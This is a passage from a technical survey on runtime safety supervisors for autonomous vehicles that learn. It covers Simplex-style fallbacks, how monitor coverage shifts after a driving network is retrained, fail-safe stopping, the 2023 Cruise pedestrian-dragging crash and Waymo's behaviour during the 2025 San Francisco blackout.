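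A fixed limit outside the learner contains some of this damage. For example, if the cruise control may never use a following gap below 1.5 seconds, manipulation can't shorten the gap any further. A safety supervisor sets such limits on the properties it enforces. It can prevent a manipulated planner from breaking the stopping-distance rule, but it would probably allow needless braking, even if a car behind then runs into the vehicle. The supervisor also helps little if the manipulated component is the perception network that supplies its inputs.

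### A human as the supervisor

The first supervisors for learning in a real vehicle were people. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018), now mainly of historical interest, describes such an experiment. According to *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* (Evans, Betz and colleagues, 2022), a safety driver in that experiment intervened whenever they thought the vehicle's position was unsafe. The driver therefore acted as monitor, switching rule and fallback controller, with no proof that any of them would work in time.

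In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same arrangement on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. Their network began with random parameters. It received the vehicle's speed and lane position, 240 distances to surrounding obstacles and the route ahead, and chose the steering and acceleration. A person could take over at any time with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals.

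The method needs no hand-written reward. When the person takes over, the algorithm gives the human's action a value of 1 and the action the network would have taken a value of −1. It then spreads these values to situations where nobody intervened, so that an action likely to lead to a takeover later also gets a low value.

The vehicle trained for 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, which comes to 2.8 hours, although the paper reports about two hours. For the first 10,000 steps it drove almost at random, and the human took over often. Takeovers then became less frequent, increased at around 50,000 steps when the researchers introduced more complex traffic, and fell again. By 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete the route without help. It also drove a second route that it had not trained on.

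In the group's simulator tests, a human supervisor did not prevent every collision. Training with a person watching led to about 32 collisions over 50,000 steps. The same kind of learner without a person had about 7,440 over a million steps, or about 12 times as many per step. The person also supplied nearly 30% of the training data, which is too much work for an owner who wants the car to drive itself.

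### Ten minutes of training on a small car

Evans and colleagues replaced the human with software. Their one-tenth-scale racing car drove round an empty track at a constant 2 m/s. A small neural network used 20 lidar distance readings to set the steering angle ten times a second.

As in Simplex, the supervisor simulates the next state and checks whether it is on a list of safe states. If it is not, the supervisor substitutes a steering angle from a simple controller that follows the centre line.

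The researchers calculated the list in advance. They divided the track map into squares of 2.5 centimetres and the possible headings into 41 angles, and started with every combination that lies on the track. They then deleted each state from which none of nine steering angles led to a state still on the list, and repeated this until nothing more dropped out. In symbols,

$$K_{i+1} = \{x \in K_i : F(x) \cap K_i \neq \varnothing\}$$

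where $K_i$ is the list after $i$ rounds and $F(x)$ contains the states the car can reach from $x$ in one step. Suppose the car is on the track but points straight at a nearby wall. If every steering angle leads into the wall, the first round deletes this state, and the next round deletes any state that can only lead there.

Every state that remains on the list has at least one safe steering angle. However, when the supervisor intervenes, it uses the centre-line controller's angle, which may not be a safe one. Evans and colleagues argue that steering towards the middle of the track is always safe, but the Simplex proof would require them to show that the controller keeps the car in states on the list.

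The network received a penalty of −1 for each intervention and no other reward. A car that could choose its speed might learn to stand still to avoid penalties, but here the speed was fixed.

The network started with random parameters and trained for about 800 steps, or two laps, without a crash. The paper doesn't give the total number of interventions, but it shows the penalties for each block of 20 steps, and these had fallen markedly by about step 400. The session took around 10 minutes, although 800 steps amount to 80 seconds of driving. The car's computer could not drive and train at the same time, so the car stopped after every 20 steps to update the network. A car in traffic cannot stop every two seconds, so it would need enough computing power to train without delaying the supervisor.

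The researchers then removed the supervisor and compared this network with one that had trained for 30,000 steps in a simulator. On the real training track, the network trained on the car took 32.5 seconds per lap, and the simulator-trained network took 35.5. The network trained on the car also swerved much less, with an average steering angle of 0.06 radians against 0.22. On a second track at 1.5 m/s, its lap time was 10.1 seconds, compared with 12.8 for the simulator-trained network.

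It is less clear that training on the real car caused the improvement. The two networks also had different rewards, since the simulator-trained one earned points for progress and for finishing a lap. Training with the supervisor also made steering much smoother in simulation, where there was no mismatch. On one simulated track, networks trained with a supervisor completed 95% of test laps after it was removed, while conventionally trained networks completed 70%. Both rates would be far too low for a road vehicle without a supervisor.

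### Retraining while the fallback drives

On a road, the supervisor would stay in place after training. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which each intervention leads to more training. In the original Simplex design, the fallback controller kept control after a takeover until somebody re-enabled the other controller. In the new system, the network retrains while the fallback drives and then gets control back.

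After a takeover, the network keeps proposing actions in shadow mode, and a model calculates where each would have taken the vehicle one step later. The learning algorithm gives a large penalty to every action that would have taken the vehicle out of the recoverable set and the normal reward to the others, and updates the network at each step. If the model is accurate, the network can learn that an action is unsafe without the vehicle having to carry it out.

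Phan and colleagues tried this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target in a field with 12 obstacles. They started it from 10,000 random positions, and the fallback took over in 456 of these runs. It drove for about 71,000 steps in total, each of which produced one update. They then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting positions:

| Retraining updates | Proposed an unrecoverable action | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
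| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Extending the original training by three million steps helped less than these 71,000 updates. Retraining during takeovers concentrates on places where the rover got into difficulty, which ordinary training may rarely visit. However, the obstacles did not move between training and test, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with this field.

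The second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin for people with diabetes. The researchers deliberately left its network undertrained. The fallback, which stops the insulin, took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. None of the tests in this study involved a real machine.

### Reliance on the supervisor

A learning algorithm can also draw the wrong conclusion when a supervisor overrides it. Suppose a car is approaching a stopped lorry and the algorithm proposes to accelerate. The supervisor brakes instead, and the car stops safely. If the algorithm attributes the safe stop to accelerating, it learns that accelerating towards lorries works well. If it correctly attributes the stop to braking, it still has no example of what accelerating would have done. It may therefore continue to rate accelerating too highly, and may propose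 it again and rely on the supervisor to brake.

In *Beyond Safe Execution*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), from the same group as the campus experiment, measured how far this can go. They trained a driving policy on recordings, then let it continue learning in a simulator behind a filter that combined a control barrier function with a short-term planner. Before online learning, the filter corrected 3.3% of the policy's actions. After online learning, a version labelled Flow-Q-only, which presumably pursued the task reward without learning from the corrections, needed correction in 37% of cases. With the filter off, this version completed 42% of trips safely, compared with 70% for the policy before online learning.

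One remedy is to penalise actions that cause an intervention, as Evans and colleagues did. Another is to train the network to imitate the action that the supervisor chose instead. Phan and colleagues compared the two remedies on a simulated inverted pendulum, using two standard learning algorithms, each trained for a million steps. In one version, the network trained on the supervisor's replacement action. In the other, it trained on its own unsafe action, with a penalty, and the fallback ended that attempt safely.

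After training, the researchers tested each network from 1,000 starting positions and ended a run as soon as the network proposed an unrecoverable action. All 1,000 runs ended this way for the network trained with replacement actions, after an average of about 15 of the 500 steps, and none did for the network trained with penalties. All 1,000 runs also failed when each unsafe action was replaced with a random recoverable one. Training with replacements included only recoverable actions, so these networks presumably never learned to rate unrecoverable ones lower.

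Yet imitation worked in a different design. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) call the learned controller the student and the fallback the teacher. When the system approaches the edge of its safe region, the teacher takes over for a set number of steps, and the algorithm stores the teacher's actions in the training data in place of the student's. The training data also includes the student's earlier experience, which helps prevent forgetting.

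The researchers tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole and on a real four-legged robot, but not on a car. They gave the simulated cart more friction than the student had experienced in training. With the teacher, the system stayed in the safe region in every trial they showed. The student left the region when it could not learn further and when it learned without a teacher. The real robot practised for 20 episodes of 15 seconds, or five minutes in total. The researchers switched off the teacher in the last episode and reported that the student had learned to walk safely by itself.

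This is consistent with the pendulum result, because Cao and colleagues gave their student much more help. The student had already trained in a simulator, and a fixed controller based on physics supplied part of each action. The reward also increased as the system moved towards the middle of the safe region, so the student could learn that some actions were worse than others even when the algorithm had replaced its unsafe actions.

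The 2026 study from Tianjin combines the two remedies. When the filter corrects an action, the policy learns to imitate the correction. The policy also learns to avoid actions for which a second network predicts many later interventions. For example, a car that enters a gap too fast may need corrections several seconds later. As the predicted number of interventions falls, the algorithm gives less weight to both imitation and avoidance, so that the policy can look for better driving than the filter's.

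Li and colleagues removed one part at a time in the simulator:

| Version | Actions corrected by the filter | Safe trips with the filter off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before online learning | 3.33% | 70.0% |
| Full method | 0.72% | 100% |
| No imitation of corrections | 4.98% | 86.4% |
| No prediction of interventions | 1.98% | 91.6% |

Here imitation helped more than discouraging interventions, the reverse of the pendulum result. The policy already drove fairly well, and when the filter corrected it, the replacement action was still a sensible one to imitate. Discouraging interventions still helped, and combining the two worked better than either alone.

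The group repeated the full method on a real vehicle, starting from 24 drives in which a human steered past an obstruction, 12 times on each side. The policy then learned online on two layouts, a blocked route and a figure-of-eight course. On the blocked route, 4.31% of the original policy's actions were corrected, compared with 0.68% of the retrained policy's. The final policy completed all 20 test drives on each layout with the filter off, and 19 of 20 on a third layout not used in training. These results are encouraging about learning, but they are weak evidence of safety because 20 successes in 20 drives are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%.

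The filter's own guarantee depends on its model of the vehicle. If $h$ is the safety margin, and in each step it may fall to a fraction $\rho$ of its previous value plus an error of up to $\epsilon$, then over a long drive the margin can fall to

$$h = -\frac{\epsilon}{1-\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.9$ and an error of 5 centimetres per step, the vehicle could end up half a metre inside the forbidden area. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles (2026)* similarly claims guaranteed safety for a controller that adjusts its parameters online, because the barrier constraints apply throughout. Such a guarantee also requires the filter to find a permitted action at every step. In the Tianjin tests, the fixed controller that combined the barrier function with the planner succeeded in 17 of 20 drives on the third layout, and one of its three failures was a collision with an obstacle.

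### Handing control back

After the fallback takes over, the supervisor must determine when the learner may drive again. Phan and colleagues used two rules. For the pendulum and the pancreas, the supervisor simulates the retrained network for several steps and returns control if it predicts no further takeover. For the rover, it waits until the vehicle is far enough from the switching boundary. Neither rule guarantees that the vehicle will reach its destination, because it might repeatedly lose progress under the network and regain only part of it under the fallback.

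Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila (2026), in *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL*, use a number $V$ that measures how much remains to be done and is zero at the goal. Their supervisor rejects an action based on its result, so a rejected action may already have increased $V$. They call this increase a debt. The fallback must lower $V$ by more than the largest possible debt before it returns control. If $V$ can be at most 100, the debt at most 3, and each recovery must lower $V$ by at least 5, every cycle lowers $V$ by at least 2 overall. The fallback therefore takes over at most $1 + 100/2 = 51$ times before the vehicle reaches the goal.

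The vehicle reached the goal in all 20 simulated runs with this rule and in 18 of 20 without it. The other two runs stopped because the supervisor found no permitted way to continue. But the learned policy alone and the fallback alone also reached the goal in all 20 runs, so these simulations do not show that the supervisor was needed. The rule may also be stricter than necessary, since it would have forbidden 742 of the 796 returns of control in the runs without it.

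The researchers also tried the supervisor on a 6,000-kilogram robot in 24 trials on asphalt and soft ground. The fallback took control eight times and returned it each time. The researchers did not verify that the robot met the conditions of their proof.

The researchers froze the policy's parameters before these trials, so it did not learn during any of them. Their proof also relies on a bound on the debt, calculated for that particular policy. If the policy changed while driving, the bound could become too small, and somebody would have to recalculate it or find one that covers every policy the learner might reach.

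### Full-size vehicles

The heaviest machine in these studies was therefore not learning online. The Tianjin vehicles were, but neither paper gives their size or weight, so they are not clear evidence about a full-size car. The vehicle in the earlier paper had a steering wheel and pedals and learned among ordinary pedestrians and traffic while a human supervised it. The vehicle in the later paper had an automatic filter, and its published tests took place on obstacle courses.

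## Does the supervisor still work after the component it watches has improved?

The Simplex proof covers any component, as long as the proof's conditions hold. Many supervisors, like the one that Musau and colleagues tested on small cars, have no such proof and prevent only some accidents, so developers have to measure how well they work. The usual measure is coverage, the share of the component's would-be accidents that the supervisor prevents.

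### The case for measuring coverage once

Coverage seems to offer a way around the millions of test miles that each new version needs. If the supervisor itself never causes an accident, then

$$\text{vehicle's accident rate} = \text{component's crash rate on its own} \times (1 - \text{coverage})$$

Suppose the component on its own would crash once in a million miles, and the supervisor prevents 99% of those crashes. The vehicle then crashes once in 100 million miles. Showing this directly takes 300 million miles without a crash, by the $3/n$ rule. Testing the component and the supervisor separately takes only 3 million miles in which the component would not have crashed on its own, and 300 simulated emergencies in which the supervisor never fails, though the combined confidence is somewhat below 95%. After retraining, the developer would repeat only the 3 million miles, because the supervisor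 has not changed.

This reasoning fits a common way of building safety cases. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes how engineers assign the protection to a simpler monitor so that they can rely less on a learned component. But Terrosi and colleagues call the shortcut illusory, because the monitor's coverage measured with one version of the component may not hold for the next.

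### Coverage depends on the component's mistakes

A supervisor usually copes better with some kinds of emergency than with others. If $c_k$ is the share of would-be crashes of type $k$ that it prevents, and $w_k$ is the proportion of the component's would-be crashes that are of that type, then

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_k w_k c_k$$

Retraining can leave every $c_k$ alone and still change the coverage, because it changes the $w_k$. Take an invented supervisor that is good at braking for stopped cars but poor at dealing with cars that cross from the side:

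| Type of would-be crash | Share prevented | Old component | New component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped car ahead | 90% | 80, of which 8 still happen | 20, of which 2 still happen |
| Car crossing from the side | 20% | 20, of which 16 still happen | 30, of which 24 still happen |
| Total | | 100, of which 24 still happen | 50, of which 26 still happen |

The new component makes half as many dangerous mistakes, but coverage falls from 76% to 48% and the vehicle crashes slightly more often.

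*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) concludes that a software checker's coverage cannot be defined without specifying the component, or the range of possible components, that it checks. In principle, changing the component can move the coverage to any value between 0 and 1. Engineers cannot solve this problem by measuring coverage in each kind of traffic situation and weighting the results by how common the situations are, because the correct weights also depend on how often the component fails in each situation. Ignoring those failure rates can make the estimate too high or too low.

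A fall in coverage does not by itself make the vehicle less safe. If the new component in the table had kept side crashes at 20, coverage would still have fallen, to 55%, but only 18 crashes would have happened instead of 24. The vehicle got worse because of the ten additional side crashes. Popov and Strigini prove more generally that the only improvements guaranteed in advance to help are those that correct some failures and introduce no new ones. Such an update has no regressions, which none of the training methods described earlier could ensure.

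Developers who see too few real failures to test a checker sometimes insert artificial faults and count how many it catches. According to Popov and Strigini, this can work for computer faults caused by cosmic rays, because stronger radiation in a laboratory can produce the same mix of faults faster. The method is much less reliable for design faults, because the inserted ones may not resemble the real ones. Testing a supervisor with an early, crash-prone version of a driving network has the same weakness.

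### Five stages of one controller

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in the CARLA driving simulator. They used reinforcement learning to train a single end-to-end network to drive, and saved it at five stages of training. Their supervisor stayed the same throughout and used no machine learning. It compared two successive lidar scans to find objects ahead and estimate their relative speed, and triggered emergency braking if the car came too close to one. The network used different sensors, so the sensors were not a shared source of error.

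The researchers planned 150 trips, each from a different starting point through 15 other places in the simulated town. They combined these with four levels of difficulty and four random seeds, which made 2,400 scenarios. The default level had 30 pedestrians and 15 other vehicles. The other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

Each version of the network first drove every scenario without the supervisor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the recorded actions with the supervisor on. They let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never reached the hazard. If the car avoided the collision, the supervisor had prevented it.

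With twice the usual number of vehicles, the results were:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without supervisor | Coverage | Crashes per km with supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.1725 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |

Without the supervisor, the networks from stages 2 and 5 were the two safest. Over 100 km, the stage 2 network would have crashed 69 times, but the supervisor prevented about 52 of those crashes, leaving 17. The stage 5 network would have crashed 51 times, but the supervisor prevented only about 31, leaving 20. The supervised car therefore crashed 18% more often with the stage 5 network, even though that network would have crashed 26% less often on its own.

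The same reversal occurred at every level of difficulty, though at the default level the rate rose only from 0.120 to 0.125 crashes per kilometre. The average over the four levels rose from 0.154 to 0.174. A developer who had measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed it stayed constant would have predicted an average of 0.107, 39% too low.

Coverage did not always fall when the network improved. At the default level, the network's own crash rate dropped from 0.95 to 0.50 between stages 1 and 2 while coverage stayed at 0.76, so reusing the stage 1 coverage figure would have given the right answer. Between stages 2 and 3, the network got worse and coverage fell too. A developer therefore can't correct an old coverage figure by applying a fixed discount.

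### How far the result can be trusted

The published tables have no confidence intervals, but a rough check is possible because each network had 600 runs at each level. If all of them ended in a crash, the standard error of the difference between two coverage figures is below 0.03, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for a fall from 0.75 to 0.60. The rise in the supervised car's crash rate is less certain. With doubled traffic, the rise is about 1.6 standard errors, which chance could produce fairly easily. Across all four levels combined, it is about 2.4 standard errors if the levels are independent, which is doubtful because they used the same 150 trips.

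The evidence is therefore stronger for the fall in coverage than for the claim that the car became less safe. Both results come from a single series of training stages, and another training run might have gone differently. Longer drives may also have contributed, because the stage 5 network got further before crashing and may have reached difficult places that the stage 2 network never reached.

All five networks also drove badly, and even the last one crashed every two to three and a half kilometres without the supervisor. Terrosi and colleagues needed many crashes to measure coverage, and they do not expect their numbers to apply to real cars. A mature network has presumably learned to avoid the easy hazards, so those that remain may be hard for the supervisor too, but this experiment does not show how large the effect would be. The set-up also prevented the supervisor from causing accidents,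 whereas in traffic needless emergency braking can cause them.

The researchers claim only that the effect exists, and that a safety argument therefore cannot assume it is rare or impossible. Their experiment supports that claim reasonably well. No replication or published reply is easy to find, but small-car tests by Musau and colleagues lend it some support, because their supervisor worked much better with one controller than with another. However, those tests compared different controllers, not successive versions of the same one.

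### Measuring coverage again after each update

The obvious remedy is to test the new component and the supervisor together after every update, as Terrosi and colleagues recommend. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on robots that improve through their own experience, similarly recommends that after a change to the policy, the monitor or the backup controller, developers jointly check detection errors, response delays and whether recovery is still possible.

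Such tests become harder as the component gets better. To measure a coverage of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, a developer needs roughly 100 would-be crashes. That takes 200 km of driving if the component would crash every 2 km, but 100 million miles if it would crash once in a million miles. The developer can concentrate on dangerous situations in simulation, but has to choose which ones to simulate, and a new version may fail in others.

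Training a component on its supervisor's interventions also affects coverage. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) turns a safety controller's interventions into new training data for the learned controller, and tests this method on tasks that include simulated driving. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether using a supervisor's alerts in training would make the loss of coverage worse. It probably would, because the training concentrates on mistakes that the supervisor already catches. For example, if a component would crash 100 times without a supervisor, and the supervisor prevents 75 of those crashes, coverage is 75%. If retraining removes 60 of those 75 and changes nothing else, interventions fall by 80% and coverage falls to 37.5%. Someone reading the intervention log might think the vehicle had become much safer, but it would still crash 25 times, as it did before retraining.

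*Who Improves the Robot?* warns that raising an alarm threshold just to reduce interventions can hide a decline in safety. Developers therefore need to record both what the component proposed and what the vehicle did, and to review separately the accidents and near misses in which the supervisor never intervened.

### Monitors fitted to one version of a network

The lidar supervisor did not depend on the network's internal workings. Some monitors do, and retraining can affect them more directly.

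One type, much like the monitor on Cheng and Yan's model car, raises an alarm when a neuron's value leaves the range recorded on the training data. Suppose that range is 0 to 3. If retraining doubled all the weights and the constant that feed the neuron and halved the weights that carry its value onward, the network's output would stay the same. But the neuron would now range from 0 to 6, and the monitor would raise alarms on familiar pictures. If retraining did the reverse, the neuron would range from 0 to 1.5, and the monitor could miss unfamiliar pictures. Real retraining is messier, but the example shows that the old ranges can become useless even when the network's behaviour has not changed.

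A second type of supervisor estimates how uncertain the network is, for instance by comparing the outputs it gives with several plausible sets of parameters. If the outputs differ by more than a threshold, the supervisor raises an alarm. A retrained network may be more confident overall, even when it is wrong, so engineers have to set the threshold again.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can work without access to the driving network. Some use an autoencoder, a separate network that compresses each camera image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that the car is in conditions it was not trained for. Retraining the driving network does not change when these alarms go off, but it can make them less useful. After training on snow, the car may drive well in snowy scenes that still trigger an alarm. It may also fail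 in new ways on ordinary dry roads, where the detector raises no alarm.

Other monitors learn directly from the component's mistakes. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) proposes a monitor that receives the same inputs as a learned component and predicts the safety risk of its output. Of the two pedestrian detectors compared earlier, the old version missed 500 pedestrians and the new version missed 400, including only 150 of the same pedestrians. If such a monitor had perfectly learned the old version's misses, it would flag only those 150 of the new version's 400. Its coverage would fall from 100% to 37.5%, and the number of missed pedestrians without an alarm would rise from 0 to 250, although the detector had improved.

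### SMARLA

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor for reinforcement learners that choose from a fixed list of actions. In each state, such a learner calculates a Q-value for every action, which estimates the total reward expected after taking that action. The monitor uses only these values and receives no direct data about the road.

The monitor first sorts the Q-values into bins of width $d$ by calculating $\lceil Q/d \rceil$, which is $Q/d$ rounded up. States whose Q-values all fall into the same bins count as one abstract state. During each drive, the monitor lists the abstract states that have occurred so far. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, then estimates the probability that the drive will end in an accident. The forest was trained on recorded drives labelled safe or unsafe. In the researchers' preferred version,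 the alarm goes off when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for this probability reaches 50%.

The monitor predicted all the violations in two standard exercises, but only 40 of the 59 collisions (68%) in 1,000 drives on a simulated three-lane motorway. It also raised 46 false alarms in those drives. Predicting a collision does not prevent it, so 68% is at best an upper limit on the share of collisions that a complete supervisor using this monitor could prevent.

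Zolfagharian and colleagues write that their monitor does not depend on the agent's level of training, because it treats the agent as a black box. This is plausible if it means that engineers can build such a monitor for an agent at any stage of training, but it does not follow that a finished monitor will still work after the agent has trained further. The researchers fitted each monitor to drives by one agent and tested it on other drives by the same agent.

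SMARLA's design gives reasons to expect that it will work less well after the agent is retrained. In the motorway tests, the bins for Q-values were 0.2 wide, so a change from 0.59 to 0.61 moves a value from bin 3 to bin 4 and can turn a familiar abstract state into a different one. SMARLA ignores any abstract state that was absent from its training data. Such states were uncommon in the tests and ignoring them did little harm, but after retraining they might make up much of a drive and leave the random forest with almost no information. Zolfagharian and colleagues found that the best bin width depends on the agent and its reward, so a developer who raised the penalty for collisions might have to choose the width again.

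Refitting the monitor after each update would solve much of this, but it requires new examples of failure. The motorway monitor learned from 4,000 drives, of which 222 were unsafe. An improved driving component fails less often, so it produces fewer examples, and examples from the old version may not match how the new one fails. Measuring how much accuracy a fitted monitor loses in practice would require running the same monitor before and after the component is retrained, which the SMARLA tests did not do.

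Supervisors with formal statistical guarantees still need to be refitted. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that checks for evidence that a learned safety certificate has stopped being valid. If the certificate is valid, the chance of a false alarm during one drive stays below a chosen level, however long the drive lasts. But the method allows updates to the policy and the certificate only between drives, and it does not limit how many real failures the monitor misses.

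### When the multiplication is valid

A different version of the short cut does survive retraining. Littlewood and Rushby (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, studied systems such as nuclear shutdown equipment and aircraft software, in which a complex part has a much simpler one to back it up. They replace the monitor's coverage with the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it could ever miss a violation of the property it monitors. If the component violates this property at a rate $f$ and the monitor is imperfect with probability $q$, then

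$$\text{rate of undetected violations} \le f \times q$$

A perfect monitor misses nothing, so a violation can go undetected only if the monitor is imperfect. An imperfect monitor may catch many violations, but the researchers cautiously assume that it catches none. Whether the monitor is perfect does not depend on which violation occurs, so once the values are known, the researchers can multiply the probability that the monitor is imperfect, $q$, by the component's violation rate to bound the rate of undetected violations. With $q = 0.001$, the bound is a thousandth of the component's own violation rate.

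After retraining, the developer has to measure $f$ again but can keep the same $q$, because a perfect monitor catches every mistake that any version of the component could make. This requires a much stronger claim about the monitor. The lidar supervisor in CARLA missed at least a quarter of the crashes in most tests, so its $q$ is 1 and the formula gives no benefit. A small $q$ requires something like a formal proof that a very simple monitor is correct. Because $q$ expresses uncertainty about a single design, any flaw in the monitor would be present in every car in the fleet.

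The worst-case guarantee of a Simplex supervisor covers the monitor and the fallback controller, and it holds whatever the watched component does. By contrast, *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on radio networks, reports that the strongest existing guarantee for an imperfect monitor starts from the monitor's measured miss rate. Retraining a car's component could change that rate, and the guarantee would then need a new measurement.

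Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for failures in anything that the component and the monitor share, such as sensors. If both use the same perception network, this term can dominate. A monitor can also miss failures if the requirements it checks are wrong. In 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 stopped because their feed tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A computer was calculating the right pumping commands but could not send them. Littlewood and Rushby argue that monitoring the fuel in the tanks would have revealed the problem, but monitoring the software's own low-level requirements would not. The equivalent for a car is to monitor the actual gap to an obstacle rather than the format of the planner's output.

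Even a supervisor that works perfectly when its assumptions hold can become less effective if the new component makes those assumptions fail more often. Suppose the supervisor's safety proof assumes that nearby drivers keep to their lanes, and a retrained planner overtakes twice as often. The proof has not changed, but the car now spends more time beside vehicles that might swerve into it. The developer again has to test the new planner and the supervisor together to find out how often this leads to an accident.

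## How safe is the fail-safe mode?

Coverage does not account for what happens after a supervisor intervenes. The car then brakes, pulls over or stops among other traffic, which may cause a different kind of harm.

### Stopping safely and staying in control

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by entering a state where it can do no harm. A lift that loses power, for example, clamps its brakes and stays where it is. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, perhaps with reduced performance. An airliner's flight controls must be fail-operational because the aircraft cannot stop in the air.

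A driverless car can switch itself off once it has stopped in a safe place, but until then something has to steer and brake. At 100 km/h, a car that brakes gently, at 3 m/s², needs about 9 seconds and 130 metres to stop. If its wheels pointed straight ahead on a bend with a radius of 500 metres, it would drift 0.8 metres sideways in about one second, roughly enough to cross the lane marking. An attentive driver can take over for those seconds, but a robotaxi needs a backup system, preferably with its own computer and power supply, so that one fault cannot disable both the main system and the backup.

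Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, sorted faults into five "degraded states". The engineering consultancy Exponent lists them in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator:

| State | Fault | What the car does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Harmless for now | Keeps working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
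| 3 | Fault that threatens the ability to drive | Pulls over, parks and turns on its hazard lights |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually under a backup system, which steers it clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

In state 4, the car is fail-operational for as long as the backup needs to find a place to stop. In state 5, it can still brake but can no longer control where it stops.

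### The minimal risk condition

Engineers call the intended end of such a manoeuvre the minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible. J3016 also explicitly excludes safety from its scope.

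The usual manoeuvres make different demands on the car. Slowing down gives everyone more time but does not end the trip. Stopping in the lane requires the least of a damaged system, but it leaves an obstacle that other drivers may hit. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to find a free space and may have to change lanes to reach it. Asking a human to take over helps only if someone responds in time. Remote staff can advise a robotaxi, but the car still has to do something safe while it waits.

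Experts disagree about whether a stop in a live lane should count as a minimal risk condition. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to the definition. He says that if a car awaiting remote help pauses in traffic where a human driver would not, its system is arguably level 3 rather than level 4. A level 3 system relies on a human to take over when it reaches its limits, while a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

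### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi began to brake a quarter of a second before it reached her, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. One twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

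Exponent's analysis in Cruise's filing attributes this second movement to a misjudged collision. The software selected its response partly from the type of object and the point of impact. Because its estimate of the pedestrian's position was inaccurate, it classified the collision as a side impact and selected a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but a map error mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the location.

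One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not track them. The car stopped because of a much simpler check, which detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others as her body resisted the car's motion. This mismatch put the car into a degraded state that required it to stop, and it came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. According to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet without this check. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then.

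Exponent found no hardware or software failure behind the crash. The car responded as its designers intended for a side collision, but this was not a side collision. Koopman argues that the software had enough information to indicate that the car might have hit a person and then lost track of her, so the car should have needed permission from remote staff before moving. Such a rule would sometimes leave a car standing in traffic after a minor bump. That seems acceptable on a city street with a 25 mph limit, but on a motorway the stopped car could cause a worse crash than the first one.

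Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 driving systems with software from the previous two years. It describes a fault that could arise after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to find out when this could happen again. It then updated the collision-detection software and reported that, with the update, the car would have stayed stationary on 2 October. Any acceptable fix has to pass that test, but software that never pulled over after a collision would pass it too, so engineers also have to check that the new version still clears the lane when it should.

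### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in the road.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before crossing. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the cars sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in traffic for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

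Even a small excess of requests can cause long delays. If remote staff can answer 30 requests a minute and cars send 36, the backlog grows by 6 a minute. After half an hour, 180 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait six minutes. These numbers are invented, but they fit the pattern that a Waymo director described to city officials. According to The Voice of San Francisco, he said the cars coped with the early stages of the blackout, and the overload came as it continued into the evening.

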